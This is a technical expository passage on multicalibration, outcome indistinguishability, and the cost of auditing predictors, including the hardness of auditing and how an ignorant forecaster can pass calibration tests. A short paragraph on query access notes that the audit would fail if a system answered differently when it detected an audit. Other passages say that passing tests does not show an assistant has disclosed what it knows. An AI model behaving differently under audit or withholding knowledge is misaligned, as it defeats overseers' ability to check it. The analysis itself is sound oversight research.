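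A different choice of test would have kept it. The combined test, which detects all four errors at once, has s = 0.2. One update with that test shifts each of the four cells by 0.2 in the right direction, making the predictions equal to the true probabilities. The result depends on which failed test the audit happens to find.

It also depends on the starting point. A predictor that assigns 1/2 to every claim passes without any repair, because S and T both average 0.5. Its D is 0.050, so it is further from the truth than the assistant was before repair. A predictor that passes can therefore be worse than one that fails, which is a good reason to start from the best model available.

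To do this safely, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues expand the collection of groups to include each set of cases that received the same value from the original model. A predictor that is multicalibrated on the larger collection is at least as accurate as the original, up to a small error, and it improves on the original wherever their predictions differ by a lot. In the example, the claims that the assistant first put at 0.4 become a group. The claims in this group that are now at 0.5 are the medical ones, which are true 60% of the time, so the audit finds a failure. Two more corrections bring the predictions to the true probabilities.

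### Finding a failed test

Step 2 is easy if the class is small enough for the algorithm to try every test. But there are already over 60 million four-attribute rules, and a class such as "all decision trees with 20 branches" is far too large to try one test at a time. For a class that large, the algorithm needs a learner, a program that uses the structure of the class to find a failed test.

Searching for a group with biased predictions becomes a learning problem if each case is labeled with its residual, y − p(x). If the predictions are too low in some group, the residuals there are positive on average, so membership in the group correlates with the labels. The learner therefore looks for a rule in the class that helps predict the labels. To cover tests that also take the prediction as input, it can run once for each predicted value, with the labels set to zero for all cases with a different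 prediction.

An agnostic learner works without assuming that some rule in the class generated the labels. A weak agnostic learner has two thresholds, ρ and a smaller one, τ. Whenever some rule in the class has a correlation with the labels above ρ, the learner must return a function h, with values between −1 and 1, whose correlation with the labels is above τ. The function h needn't belong to the class or be close to the best rule. It is enough here because the proof that the algorithm stops used only the facts that the weights correlate with the error and that their squares are at most 1. An update along h lowers D by at least τ². If the learner doesn't return a function with correlation above τ, no rule in the class has a correlation above ρ, and the algorithm can stop.

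Conversely, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any efficient algorithm for multicalibration gives an efficient weak agnostic learner for the same groups. The learner trains a multicalibrated predictor on the labels, which now run from −1 to 1, and returns the sign of its prediction for each case. If a rule in the class correlates with the labels, then the labels must average well away from zero on some group. The predictor's values must reflect that average, so their signs correlate with the labels too. The two tasks are therefore equally hard up to polynomial factors, and agnostic learning is known to be hard for many natural classes.

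Another standard way to describe the learner is as an oracle for empirical risk minimisation (ERM), meaning a subroutine that the analysis assumes is available. The oracle takes a list of cases, each with a positive or negative number, and returns the rule in the class with the largest weighted sum. If the numbers are residuals, it returns the group with the largest bias on the sample.

In practice, ordinary regression software is used to search for failed tests. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) describes a general form of the algorithm in which candidate corrections come from ridge regression or decision trees fitted to the residuals. The algorithm then uses a separate validation sample to find the candidate with the largest violation and to decide when to stop. Unlike an oracle, this software isn't guaranteed to find a failed test whenever one exists.

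### How much data it takes

The number of cases needed to check many tests at once grows slowly with the number of tests. By a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), about 1,060 cases are enough to estimate how often a single test accepts real outcomes, to within 0.05 and with 99% confidence. About 4,600 are enough to do the same for 60 million tests simultaneously. The chance of a bad estimate for any one test falls exponentially with the number of cases, so the number needed for N tests grows only in proportion to (log N)/ε², where ε is the allowed error.

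Building a predictor is harder because the rounds depend on each other. The algorithm uses the data to choose each correction, so if it audits the corrected predictor on the same data, the predictor may pass by chance. Dwork and colleagues note that one can instead draw a fresh sample for every round. With about 1/ε² rounds, this raises the total sample size to log N/ε⁴.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce the amount of data needed by limiting what the algorithm learns about its sample. For each cell, the algorithm submits its current prediction. If the prediction is roughly right, the algorithm learns only that. Otherwise it receives a corrected value with some noise. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any result can depend on a single record, so the corrections can't follow the quirks of a particular sample. For tolerance α and groups that make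 up at least a share γ of the population, this reduces the sample size's dependence on α and γ from 1/(α⁶γ⁶) to 1/(α^5.5 γ^1.5).

Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, remove the need for extra cases for any fixed, finite set of tests that take the case, the prediction and the outcome as inputs. Their algorithm needs about log N/ε² cases in total, no more than a single audit needs, up to logarithmic factors. It works through the training cases in order and fixes its prediction for each one before using the outcome, so every outcome is fresh evidence.

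Multicalibration needs more, and the reason is the number of tests it involves. The recent work measures the error within a group by the ECE, counting only the group's members and weighting each slice by its share of the whole population:

Σᵥ | E[g(x) · 1{p(x) = v} · (y − v)] |

Here g(x) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, and 1{p(x) = v} is 1 when the prediction is v. The multicalibration error is the largest such sum over all groups. Spreading cases over many predicted values doesn't hide an error, because the sum adds up the errors across those values. Bounding the sum requires a test with the right sign for each value of v. A predictor needs about 1/ε values to keep the rounding error below ε, which gives 2^(1/ε) patterns of signs for each group. The logarithm of the number of tests is then about log N + 1/ε, where N is now the number of groups. Dividing by ε² gives log N/ε²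 + 1/ε³.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no algorithm can achieve multicalibration with fewer than about 1/ε³ observations, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof constructs a hard problem with roughly 1/ε kinds of case, whose true probabilities rise like a staircase with steps of uncertain height. It uses a small collection of groups whose combinations can approximate any division of the staircase into a lower and an upper part. A predictor that is multicalibrated on these groups must be close to p\*, so it must get most of the 1/ε steps right to within about ε. Each step takes about 1/ε² observations, which gives a total of about 1/ε³.

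Such a lower bound can't hold for calibration alone, since a predictor that always outputs the base rate is calibrated, and estimating the base rate takes only about 1/ε² cases. The same rate holds if the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks. Ten groups, for example, divide the population into at most 1,024 parts by membership, and a predictor can use the average outcome in each part. More cases are needed once the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks, even as slowly as a power of log(1/ε).

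The need for data rises steeply with the number of possible outcomes. According to Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, the data needed grows as (1/ε)ᵏ⁺² when the predictor states k averages instead of one. This follows from the count of sign patterns, because k numbers, each with about 1/ε possible values, give (1/ε)ᵏ different predictions. With four possible diagnoses, the predictor states three probabilities, which determine the fourth, so the exponent is 5 and halving ε multiplies the data by 32. They prove the same exponent for k linked statistics, such as the mean, variance and skewness of a hospital stay. Calibrating the full distributions that outcome indistinguishability can require therefore takes a lot of data, although passing a fixed list of tests on them still takes little.

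An intermediate standard, stronger than multiaccuracy but easier to meet than multicalibration, requires calibration overall and multiaccuracy on every group. The assistant in the two-group example met this standard before the repair. In *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, Lu, Noarov and Roth (November 2026) determined the resources needed to meet it. The table ignores constants and logarithms of 1/ε, and its last column applies when N is small enough for the last term to dominate.

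| Guarantee | Cases with known outcomes | Growth when ε is halved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N fixed tests | log N/ε² | 4 times |
| Calibration and multiaccuracy, randomised predictor | log N/ε² + 1/ε^(5/2) | 5.7 times |
| Calibration and multiaccuracy, deterministic predictor | log N/ε² + (log N)^(1/3)/ε^(8/3) | 6.3 times |
| Multicalibration, either kind of predictor | log N/ε² + 1/ε³ | 8 times |

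These rates describe how much data the best algorithm needs in the worst case. A builder with a fixed sample also has to decide when to stop correcting the predictor. Ye and Li find a trade-off in simulations, because further rounds of correction can overfit the sample and reduce overall accuracy. They recommend stopping early. In the same simulations, random forests often had a lower squared error than a linear model but a larger bias within some groups, so a predictor with good overall accuracy still needs to be audited.

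### Randomised and deterministic predictors

A randomised predictor draws its prediction at random from a distribution that depends on the case. Until 2026, every algorithm that reached the 1/ε³ rate for multicalibration produced a predictor of this kind. Noarov and Roth object that two identical people can then get different predictions by chance, and that randomness makes a predictor harder to audit and its results harder to reproduce.

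Tossing a randomized predictor's coins once and keeping the results can ruin its calibration. In Noarov and Roth's example, there are two equally common cases, and the outcome is always no in the first and always yes in the second. For the first case, the predictor gives 1/3 with probability 2/3 and otherwise gives 2/3. For the second, it does the reverse. The second case then accounts for exactly a third of the predictions of 1/3 and two thirds of the predictions of 2/3, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. But if each case is permanently assigned one of these two values, the ECE is at least 1/6.

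Fixing the coin tosses can cause trouble when cases recur. If every case is rare, the fixed tosses average out over the population, and if a case is very common, the learner can estimate its rate directly without a coin. But with only about 1/ε³ training cases, neither method works for the wide range of cases whose share of the population is between about ε³ and about ε. Noarov and Roth solve this by giving each case a confidence interval based on how often it appeared in the data, and by allowing only random predictions near that interval. The more common a case is, the less its prediction can vary, so holding it to one value does less harm. Their deterministic predictor matches the 1/ε³ rate, while earlier deterministic methods needed about 1/ε⁶ training cases.

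For calibration plus multiaccuracy, randomness does reduce the amount of data needed, as the table shows. The randomised algorithm of Lu, Noarov and Roth learns a fine-grained score, then rounds it at random to one of the two nearest grid points, with probabilities that keep the average score unchanged. Rounding therefore adds no error to any group's average, and on a suitably spaced grid the calibration errors at neighbouring points nearly cancel. No deterministic algorithm can match this rate when the number of groups is moderate.

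### Classes too large to list

An infinite class can still be simple. There are infinitely many rules of the form "income above t", but they can't separate people in many different ways. The VC dimension of a class, written d, is the size of the largest set of cases that its rules can split in every possible way. For the income rules, it is 1. In bounds on the amount of data needed, d usually replaces log N. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) shows that for tests that don't take the prediction as input, a closely related quantity called the fat-shattering dimension determines how much data learning requires. It counts only the splits that a class of numerical functions can make by a clear margin.

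The algorithms with the best rates for multicalibration go through the groups one by one, or through a finite list that approximates them. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, gives an algorithm that accesses the class only through an ERM oracle. It needs about d/ε³ cases and about d/ε⁶ calls to the oracle, while earlier algorithms of this kind needed 1/ε⁷ cases or more. Under a mild assumption on the cases, it can produce a deterministic predictor.

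Going through a list needs only 1/ε³ + d/ε² cases, while using the oracle takes about 19 times as many if ε is 0.05 and d is 400. Okoroafor proves that the extra cases are unavoidable once d reaches about 1/ε, for any learner that makes a reasonable number of oracle calls. This lower bound applies only to learners that get all their information about the class from the oracle, so a learner that exploits the structure of a particular class, such as decision trees, might need fewer cases.

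Swap multicalibration, in which the group may vary with the predicted value, needs about d/ε³ cases even with unlimited computing power. For rich classes, this is more than ordinary multicalibration needs. In the ordinary version, for some classes, it is computationally easier to learn a multicalibrated predictor with an oracle than to estimate the error of a predictor someone else has trained.

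## How much computing power do the predictor and its checkers need?

The update algorithm builds each failed test into the predictor, so predictors that pass more demanding tests tend to be larger. A common measure of size is the number of logic gates in a circuit, a fixed network that computes an answer from the bits of its input. Dwork and colleagues bound the size of a passing predictor at each access level. Their bounds don't depend on how complicated the true probabilities are, but they rise very steeply as the tests get more access.

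### How the predictor grows

Let s now stand for the number of gates in a test. To correct its prediction on a case, the predictor runs the failed test twice, once with the outcome set to yes and once with it set to no. If the tests use no information about the predictor beyond its prediction on that case, the current predictor has already computed any prediction they use. Each round then adds about 2s gates, and after roughly 1/ε² rounds the predictor has about s/ε² gates.

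Tests with oracle access also need the predictor's answers on other cases. The finished predictor can't call an outside program for these answers, so each new predictor must contain a full copy of the current one for every query. If a test makes q queries per run, the two runs need 2q copies, and the old prediction needs one more. Each copy contains the copies from earlier rounds, so every round multiplies the size by about 2q + 1. The final size is at most s · q^(O(1/ε²)), where O(1/ε²) means some constant times 1/ε².

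With code access, a test's work may grow with the length of the code. If tests can be as large as the square of the predictor's size, adding one squares the predictor's size, and the next test, which reads the longer code, squares it again. The exponent doubles every round, so the final size is s^(2^(O(1/ε²))), which is doubly exponential in 1/ε². Some uses of the code require much less computation. Tests that only run the code q times require little more computation than tests with q queries, and if the extra work grows no faster than the square root of the code's length, about s/ε⁴ gates are enough.

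The table compares the three cases for s = 1,000, q = 10 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors. With these values, the algorithm needs at most 25 rounds.

| What the tests use | Effect of one round | Gates after 25 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most the prediction on the case at hand | Adds s | 25,000 |
| Ten queries | Multiplies the size by q | 10²⁸ |
| The code, with work up to the square of its size | Squares the size | about 10^(100 million) |

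These are worst-case limits on what the construction needs, and the last one is useless at these values. A test with 1,000 gates can read a file of at most about 1,000 bits. A table of the true probabilities for all such files would have about 10³⁰¹ entries and pass every test. That last limit becomes informative if ε stays fixed as the files get longer, because the predictor's size then grows only as a power of the file's length, while the table's size grows exponentially.

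### Passing tests larger than the predictor

A test that reads a predictor's whole code is usually larger than the predictor, so the code-access result implies that a predictor can pass tests larger than itself. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, call such a predictor a supersimulator. For ε = 0.1, they show that every process with yes-or-no outcomes has a predictor of some size S that passes every test with up to S¹⁰⁰ gates. S is at most a fixed power of the file's length, no matter how complicated the process is.

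According to at least three earlier arguments, a predictor must be larger than the tests it passes. Those arguments apply when the size of the tests is fixed in advance, but Dwork and Tankala let it depend on the process. To see why this helps, suppose we start with a small predictor and look for a test it fails, among tests up to the 100th power of its size. If we find one, we correct the predictor, which makes it about as large as the test, and search again up to the 100th power of the new size. At this tolerance there can be at most 25 corrections, so some search must find no such test, and the current predictor then passes tests far larger than itself.

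Nobody can say in advance at which stage this will happen. For n-bit files, the guaranteed upper limit on S is around n^(10³⁰⁰), so the argument proves existence without giving a practical method. It still shows a limit on oversight, because a checker with far more computing power than the predictor may be unable to detect the predictor's errors from outcomes.

### Cheap tests that demand a powerful predictor

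Dwork and colleagues also prove that, under a plausible assumption, much of the growth caused by queries is unavoidable. Their example is counting cliques. A graph is a set of points, some joined by lines, and a k-clique is a set of k points all joined to one another. The fastest known algorithms for counting k-cliques in a graph with n points take a number of steps that grows as nᶜᵏ, where c is a constant.

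Anyone who can count (k − 1)-cliques can use them to count k-cliques. Adding up the number of (k − 1)-cliques among each point's neighbours counts every k-clique k times, so dividing the total by k gives the answer. For example, if four people all know each other, each person's three acquaintances form three pairs. The total is 12, and dividing by 3 gives 4 trios.

This becomes a prediction problem if we divide the population into equal parts, each with questions about cliques of one size. Each case contains a graph and specifies a random selection of the binary digits of its clique count. The outcome is yes if an odd number of the selected digits are 1. Each part has one test. The test for the easiest part computes the answer itself. Every other test queries the predictor about cliques one size smaller among the neighbours of each point, uses the shortcut to combine the answers, and accepts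 if the outcome matches the result. This takes about n³ steps, however large the cliques are.

Suppose a predictor passes all of these tests. In the easiest part, real outcomes always match the test's answer, so simulated outcomes must nearly always match it too. The predictor is therefore right about almost all of the easiest questions. The test for the next size can then rely on the predictor's answers, and a predictor that passes it must be right about that size as well. The same argument applies to each larger size, up to the largest cliques, which no test could have counted without the predictor's answers.

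A predictor can still pass while getting a few cases wrong, and the shortcut might query exactly those cases. With k parts, Dwork and colleagues set ε = 1/(100k), which limits predictions on the wrong side of 1/2 to 6% of the cases in each part. The tests then use Goldreich and Rothblum's method, which replaces a question about one graph with questions about several random graphs, whose answers together determine the answer to the original question. Repeating this and taking a majority vote makes errors rare on every graph the test needs, so the 6% error limit doesn't grow from one part to the next.

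A predictor that passes the tests needs about as much time as it takes to count k-cliques, which is also about the time needed to compute the true probabilities. If the fastest known algorithms are the best possible, counting 30-cliques takes at least n²⁰ steps. Under that assumption, for graphs with 1,000 points, the predictor needs at least 10⁶⁰ steps, while each test takes about 10⁹. If tests of the same size could see only the prediction being tested, a predictor with about 10¹⁶ gates would pass.

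This result assumes that every randomised algorithm for counting k-cliques needs a number of steps that grows as n to a power proportional to k. The assumption is unproved, but an algorithm that did substantially better would also refute a counting version of the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture in complexity theory. The lower bound's exponent is proportional to 1/ε, so it doesn't match the construction's, which is proportional to 1/ε².

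A second result uses the milder assumption that BPP ≠ PSPACE. BPP contains the problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time, and PSPACE contains those solvable with polynomial memory and no time limit. If the two differ, there is a process for which no polynomial-time predictor can pass a certain set of fast tests with query access, even though the set is modest in size. This example is further from practice, because computing the real outcomes may take exponential time and the tolerance shrinks as the files get longer.

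### The case for query access

These results support the demand that auditors be able to query a program as well as see its past predictions. In the clique example, an auditor who has only records would have to approve some predictor with about 10¹⁶ gates, which is far too small to count 30-cliques. An auditor with the same computing power who could also query the predictor would reject it, even though this auditor couldn't count 30-cliques either.

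An overseer of an AI system could use the same approach, checking the system's answers to hard questions against its answers to easier ones. This works in the clique example because each hard question breaks down into easier ones by a known rule, the overseer can check the easiest questions directly, and the queries go to the same fixed function that made the predictions. Real problems may lack these features. For example, the argument would fail if a developer gave auditors a different version of the system, or if the system answered differently when it detected an audit.

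Query access also makes the standard harder to meet. A predictor that can count 10-cliques but answers 1/2 to every question about 11-cliques fails, because its answers about 10-cliques determine the correct answers about 11-cliques. Working those out would multiply its running time by about n, and each further increase in clique size would multiply it by about n again. A predictor may therefore fail this kind of test only because it ran out of time.

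### Searching for a failed test

The auditor in the clique example has only 30 tests and can run them all. Most classes of interest are too large for that, so the auditor has to search, and for multicalibration this search is as hard as weak agnostic learning. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), Michael Kearns and his co-authors proved a similar equivalence for two other fairness criteria, equal rates of positive decisions and equal false positive rates across groups. They note that heuristic learning programs often succeed on problems that are hard in the worst case, and that the same programs can serve as auditors.

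When a heuristic auditor finds a group on which the predictor fails, anyone can confirm the failure with a fresh sample. But finding no such group doesn't show that the predictor passes, because the auditor may have missed one.

*Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) proves that auditing is computationally hard even when the auditor only has to give a verdict, without naming a harmed group. It also shows how to get a guarantee for some kinds of data. Learning is easier when the cases follow a well-behaved distribution, so the auditor first tests whether the data look like that. If they do, and the auditor finds no significantly harmed group, it can certify that the classifier is fair.

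### What a finite sample can show

Some errors cannot be audited, however much computing power the auditor has. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) explains that no finite sample is enough to audit the expected calibration error (ECE) of an arbitrary predictor, because the predictor may use any number of different values.

Take a predictor whose predictions all lie close to 1/2 but are spread over a trillion different values. In one world, each case's chance of a yes equals its prediction. In another, a single coin toss for each value decides the outcome of every case that receives that value. The ECE is zero in the first world and about 1/2 in the second, but the auditor can't tell the two worlds apart until a value appears twice in the sample, which is unlikely before about a million cases. The sample the auditor needs grows without limit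 as the number of values increases.

Restricting the checker solves this problem. Gopalan and colleagues list two restricted versions of calibration that an auditor can check efficiently. One allows only weights that change gradually with the prediction. The other checks the average error over intervals of predictions, such as 0.6 to 0.7.

Calibration decision loss measures how much a decision maker could lose by trusting the predictions. It is the largest reduction in any proper loss, within a fixed range, that someone could achieve by first transforming the predictions with a fixed rule. If every rule is allowed, this is as impossible to audit as the ECE. Auditing becomes feasible if the rules must be monotone, meaning that they never reverse the order of two predictions. It becomes impossible again if all gradually changing rules are allowed, even though gradual weights cause no trouble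 in the other setting. This is because decisions have thresholds, and a gradually changing rule can cross a threshold any number of times with very small changes, so it can pick out almost any set of values. A monotone rule crosses each threshold at most once.

### Estimating the multicalibration error

Rounding predictions to m values solves the problem of unlimited values but leaves a computational problem. Okoroafor studies how to estimate a given predictor's multicalibration error, as a regulator or customer would need to do. This error adds up the sizes of a group's errors at all m values, so an ERM oracle can find the worst group only after the auditor has chosen, for each value, whether to look for predictions that are too high or too low. There are 2ᵐ possible combinations of these choices.

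The swap error allows a different group at each value. It is easier to compute because the auditor can search separately at each value, once in each direction. The table shows the resources needed for m = 20, ε = 0.05 and a class with VC dimension d = 400, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| What the auditor estimates | Cases with known outcomes | Oracle calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swap error, within ε | md/ε² = 3,200,000 | 2m = 40 |
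| Ordinary error, within ε | (d + m)/ε² = 168,000 | 2ᵐ, about a million |
| Ordinary error, within a factor of √m (about 4.5) and ε | d/ε² = 160,000 | fewer than 4m = 80 |

A million calls may be feasible, but a predictor that states whole percentages has 101 values, and the exhaustive search would take more than 10³⁰ calls. It is also not clear that checking needs less data than learning. For predictors with about 1/ε values, the exhaustive method needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε² cases, while *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* reports that learning needs about 1/ε³ for small collections of groups. Okoroafor's lower bounds for checking are well below these figures (√d/ε² for the ordinary error), so a checking method that needs fewer cases might still exist.

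A much faster method for the ordinary error probably doesn't exist. Okoroafor's proof uses a reduction from MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a graph into two sides so that as many lines as possible cross between them. Each point becomes a predicted value, and each line becomes three cases. Choosing "too high" or "too low" at a value puts that point on one side or the other, and the worst group then collects the lines that cross. Even approximating the best division beyond a certain accuracy is NP-hard. So unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly, no efficient auditor can estimate the error to within a small constant factor.

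This holds even for classes in which the oracle's task takes only linear time. A good learner is enough to make a good auditor for the criteria that Kearns and his co-authors studied, but not here. An auditor can still search efficiently for one group with a large error at one predicted value. It is hard to detect a group whose errors are small at each value but add up.

Learning remains feasible for the same classes because the way the learner chooses its predictions guarantees that the finished predictor passes, so the learner never has to compute the predictor's error. Someone who receives only the finished predictor doesn't have that guarantee and may be unable to confirm that it passes, even when it does.

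A developer who wants others to be able to check the claim can aim for a small swap error instead. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so a low estimate certifies that both are small, though this requires more data. A high estimate is less conclusive. The swap error can be up to m times the ordinary error, so a predictor that meets the ordinary standard may still fail this check.

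## Can a forecaster who knows nothing pass the tests?

A forecaster who knows nothing can pass a very wide range of tests. For example, a person who knows nothing about the weather can announce a chance of rain every day and end up calibrated, whatever the weather does. Economists and statisticians proved this in the 1990s, two decades before multicalibration. Their setting has no fixed population to learn from. Each day the forecaster states a probability and then learns the outcome, and an adversary may choose the outcomes to make the forecasts look bad.

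### Calibration against any sequence

In 1982, Dawid proposed calibration as a check on daily forecasts. He proved that a forecaster who states the true probabilities is almost certain to be calibrated in the long run. By the same argument, a Bayesian who starts from any prior and updates it on every outcome must be practically certain of ending up calibrated. Poor calibration therefore shows that something is wrong with the forecasts. Later researchers asked whether good calibration shows that the forecasts have any merit.

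An adversary can defeat any forecaster who follows a rule without randomness. It makes the day dry whenever the forecast chance of rain is 50% or more, and wet whenever it is lower. Every forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points, and the errors at any one forecast value all go in the same direction. The forecaster can avoid this by choosing forecasts partly at random. This works even if the adversary knows the forecaster's method and all the earlier forecasts, as long as it has to fix today's weather before it learns today's forecast.

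Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof of their 1998 theorem that a randomising forecaster can be calibrated on every possible sequence. The proof treats forecasting as a game against Nature, meaning whatever produces the outcomes. Suppose Nature must announce its strategy, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster can then work out each day's chance of rain and round it to the nearest 10%, say. Over a long run, it will rain on roughly 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%. Since this works against every strategy Nature might announce, the minimax theorem implies that some randomised strategy does equally well without the announcement, and it requires no knowledge of meteorology.

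Calibration over all days is a weak requirement, and checking rules strengthen it. A checking rule picks out certain days, such as even-numbered days or days that follow three dry ones, and may also depend on the forecast. Calibration on the days each rule picks out is the equivalent of multicalibration for sequences. In 2003 Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed that a randomising forecaster can achieve it for all the rules a computer program could carry out. As Foster and Vohra explain, this guarantees only that at some distant date the past forecasts will fit the past outcomes, and the forecaster may still know nothing about what comes next.

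### Exams that never fail the truth

Sandroni showed in 2003 that the problem extends well beyond calibration tests. Let an exam be any procedure that passes or fails a forecaster based on the whole record of forecasts and outcomes. Sandroni considered exams that end after a fixed number of days and that, whatever the true process is, have probability at least 1 − ε of passing a forecaster who states the true probabilities. For every such exam, some randomised forecaster who knows only the exam's rules passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence of outcomes.

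Suppose a test lasts one day and may fail a truthful forecaster at most 5% of the time (ε = 5%). It may fail someone who forecast a 1% chance of rain if it then rains, because a truthful forecaster would rarely be so unlucky. But it can't fail a forecast of 50%, whether or not it rains, because a truthful forecaster who said 50% would then fail half the time. An ignorant forecaster can therefore say 50% and pass. Over many days the ignorant forecaster needs a cleverer strategy, and the minimax theorem again shows that one exists. Foster and Vohra explain that Nature gains nothing by randomising, because a random choice among processes is itself a process. If Nature had a random strategy that nobody could beat, a forecaster could use that strategy to make forecasts.

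Keeping the test secret doesn't help much, because the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of tests. If each test passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, so does the mixture. Using log loss doesn't help either, because the tester would have to know in advance how random the process is. Olszewski and Sandroni extended the theorem to tests that may take infinitely long to pass a forecaster, as long as any failure comes in finite time and the test uses only the forecasts actually made. Shmaya then showed that the theorem holds even without the finite-time requirement.

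The forecasting literature calls these exams tests. Dwork and colleagues point out two ways they differ from the tests in outcome indistinguishability, which they call distinguishers. First, a forecaster wants to pass an exam as often as possible, whereas a distinguisher should accept simulated outcomes exactly as often as real ones. Second, an exam must pass every truthful forecaster, so an ignorant forecaster only has to do as well as a truthful one would under the process that makes passing hardest, which may be nothing like the real process.

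Their example is a procedure that compares the rates of yes outcomes in two groups and rejects with a probability equal to the gap. If the true rates are 10% and 90%, it rejects 80% of the time even when every forecast is true, so it is useless as an exam. It makes sense as a distinguisher, because the simulated outcomes should show the same gap as the real ones. The equivalence with multicalibration connects exams to distinguishers by turning a collection of distinguishers that use the prediction into a collection of calibration checks. True probabilities always pass these checks, but a forecaster who knows nothing can pass them too.

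### Betting against the forecaster

The minimax proofs show that a strategy exists but don't show how to find it. Collina and colleagues describe an efficient algorithm based on an imaginary opponent who bets on the forecaster's failures. Each of N tests gives a weight a(x, p) between −1 and 1 to a case x with prediction p. The test's bias after T rounds is the average of a(x, p)(y − p), where y is the outcome. The class includes the negative of every test to detect bias in both directions.

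1. The opponent starts with one unit of stake, spread equally over the tests.
2. When a case x arrives, the forecaster computes the average weight W(p) of all the tests at each possible prediction p, using the stakes. If the forecaster states p and the outcome is y, the opponent wins W(p)(y − p).
3. The forecaster chooses a prediction, if necessary at random, so that the opponent's expected winnings are about zero for either outcome.
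4. The opponent moves stake towards the tests that would have won, and the next round begins.

Step 3 is always possible. If W(1) is zero or positive, the forecaster can safely state 1, because y − 1 is never positive. If W(0) is zero or negative, the forecaster can safely state 0, because y is never negative. Otherwise W is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it changes sign somewhere in between. Suppose the predictions are whole percentages and W is 0.6 at 49% and −0.3 at 50%. The forecaster states 49% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. The opponent's expected winnings are 0.002 whether the outcome is yes or no, and a finer grid makes them smaller.

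In step 4 the opponent follows a no-regret rule, meaning that its total winnings can't fall far behind what it would have won by betting everything on the best single test. A standard rule multiplies each stake by an exponential function of the test's latest gain and then rescales the stakes. With a well-chosen learning rate, it falls behind by at most √(2T ln N). Since the opponent expects to win almost nothing, no test can have accumulated a large bias:

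expected largest bias ≤ √(2 ln N / T), plus a small rounding error

For 100 tests and ε = 0.05, the bound is 2 ln 100/0.05², or about 3,700 rounds. A million tests would need only three times as many rounds. The argument makes no assumption about the outcomes, so they may come from an adversary or from a world that keeps changing.

*Predictions as statements and decisions* describes a related method called defensive forecasting. A sceptic bets against the forecasts and must reveal, before each forecast, how the bet will depend on it. The forecaster can then choose forecasts that never let the sceptic's capital grow. If the bets change continuously with the forecast, the forecaster doesn't need randomness, because it can state the value at which W crosses zero. This is consistent with the adversary's victory over fixed rules, because the adversary relies on a sharp distinction between forecasts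 just below 50% and those just above, which a continuous bet can't make.

Neither method requires any expertise. Suppose the cases are drug applications. An assistant that has studied every trial can pass, but so can one that only runs the tests on each file and keeps the opponent's accounts. The second assistant's forecasts still protect a listener from every systematic error the tests can detect, because it learns any pattern in the outcomes that would otherwise leave its forecasts with a lasting bias on one of the tests. But passing is not evidence that either assistant knows more than those patterns, or that an assistant that does know more has disclosed it.

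### The cost of multicalibration

The rate of √(log N / T) applies to a fixed list of tests. Multicalibration requires many more tests, as it does for predictors trained on a fixed sample. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the total error over T rounds must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3) in the worst case. The average error therefore shrinks no faster than T^(−1/3), so reaching an average error of ε takes about 1/ε³ rounds. Existing algorithms match this bound up to logarithmic factors.

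The exponent comes from a trade-off between rounding and noise. Suppose a forecaster who knows the true probabilities makes 8,000 forecasts, rounded to 20 values. Ignoring constants, rounding adds an error of 1/20 per forecast, or 400 in total. Each value gets 400 forecasts, so by chance its number of yes outcomes is off by about √400 = 20, which also adds up to 400 over the 20 values. More values would reduce the rounding error but add noise, so about 20 values is the best balance, with an average error of about 0.05.

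When calibration is the only test, a forecaster can do better by shading forecasts away from the truth so that errors cancel. The best known algorithm has a total error slightly below T^(2/3) over T rounds, while the best known lower bound is about T^0.544. The proof for multicalibration uses three groups to rule out this gain. In its hard example, the forecaster sees each case's true probability. One group contains forecasts well above that probability, another contains forecasts well below it, and the third contains forecasts close to it. Forecasters who often depart from the truth build up bias in one of the first two groups, and those who stay close to it build up noise in the third.

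These groups depend on the forecast. When groups may depend only on the case, the pattern is the same as for a fixed sample. Multicalibration over a fixed number of groups is no harder than ordinary calibration, but the T^(2/3) bound applies again once the number of groups can grow like (log T)³.

The hard example also shows that multicalibration error is a poor measure of what a forecaster knows. A forecaster who knows every true probability still has an error of order T^(2/3), and algorithms that start with no knowledge guarantee an error nearly as small on every sequence.

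### Asking for a whole theory

The theorems assume that the examiner sees only the forecasts actually made and must pass a forecaster who gives the true probabilities, whatever the process. Dekel and Feinberg dropped the first assumption in 2006 by asking the forecaster to submit a complete theory in advance, including its predictions after histories that never happen. For every theory, there is a set of sequences that is small in a topological sense but has probability 1 under the theory. The test fails the theory if the real sequence falls outside that set. An ignorant forecaster could still pass this test by choosing a theory at random, but modified versions prevent this, including one that Olszewski and Sandroni construct in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009).

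This resembles the case for query access, since a theory reveals more than a record of past predictions does. But the extra information is hard to use. Foster and Vohra note that even a test designed to fail forecasters in finite time may take an extremely long and unpredictable number of days to fail an ignorant one.

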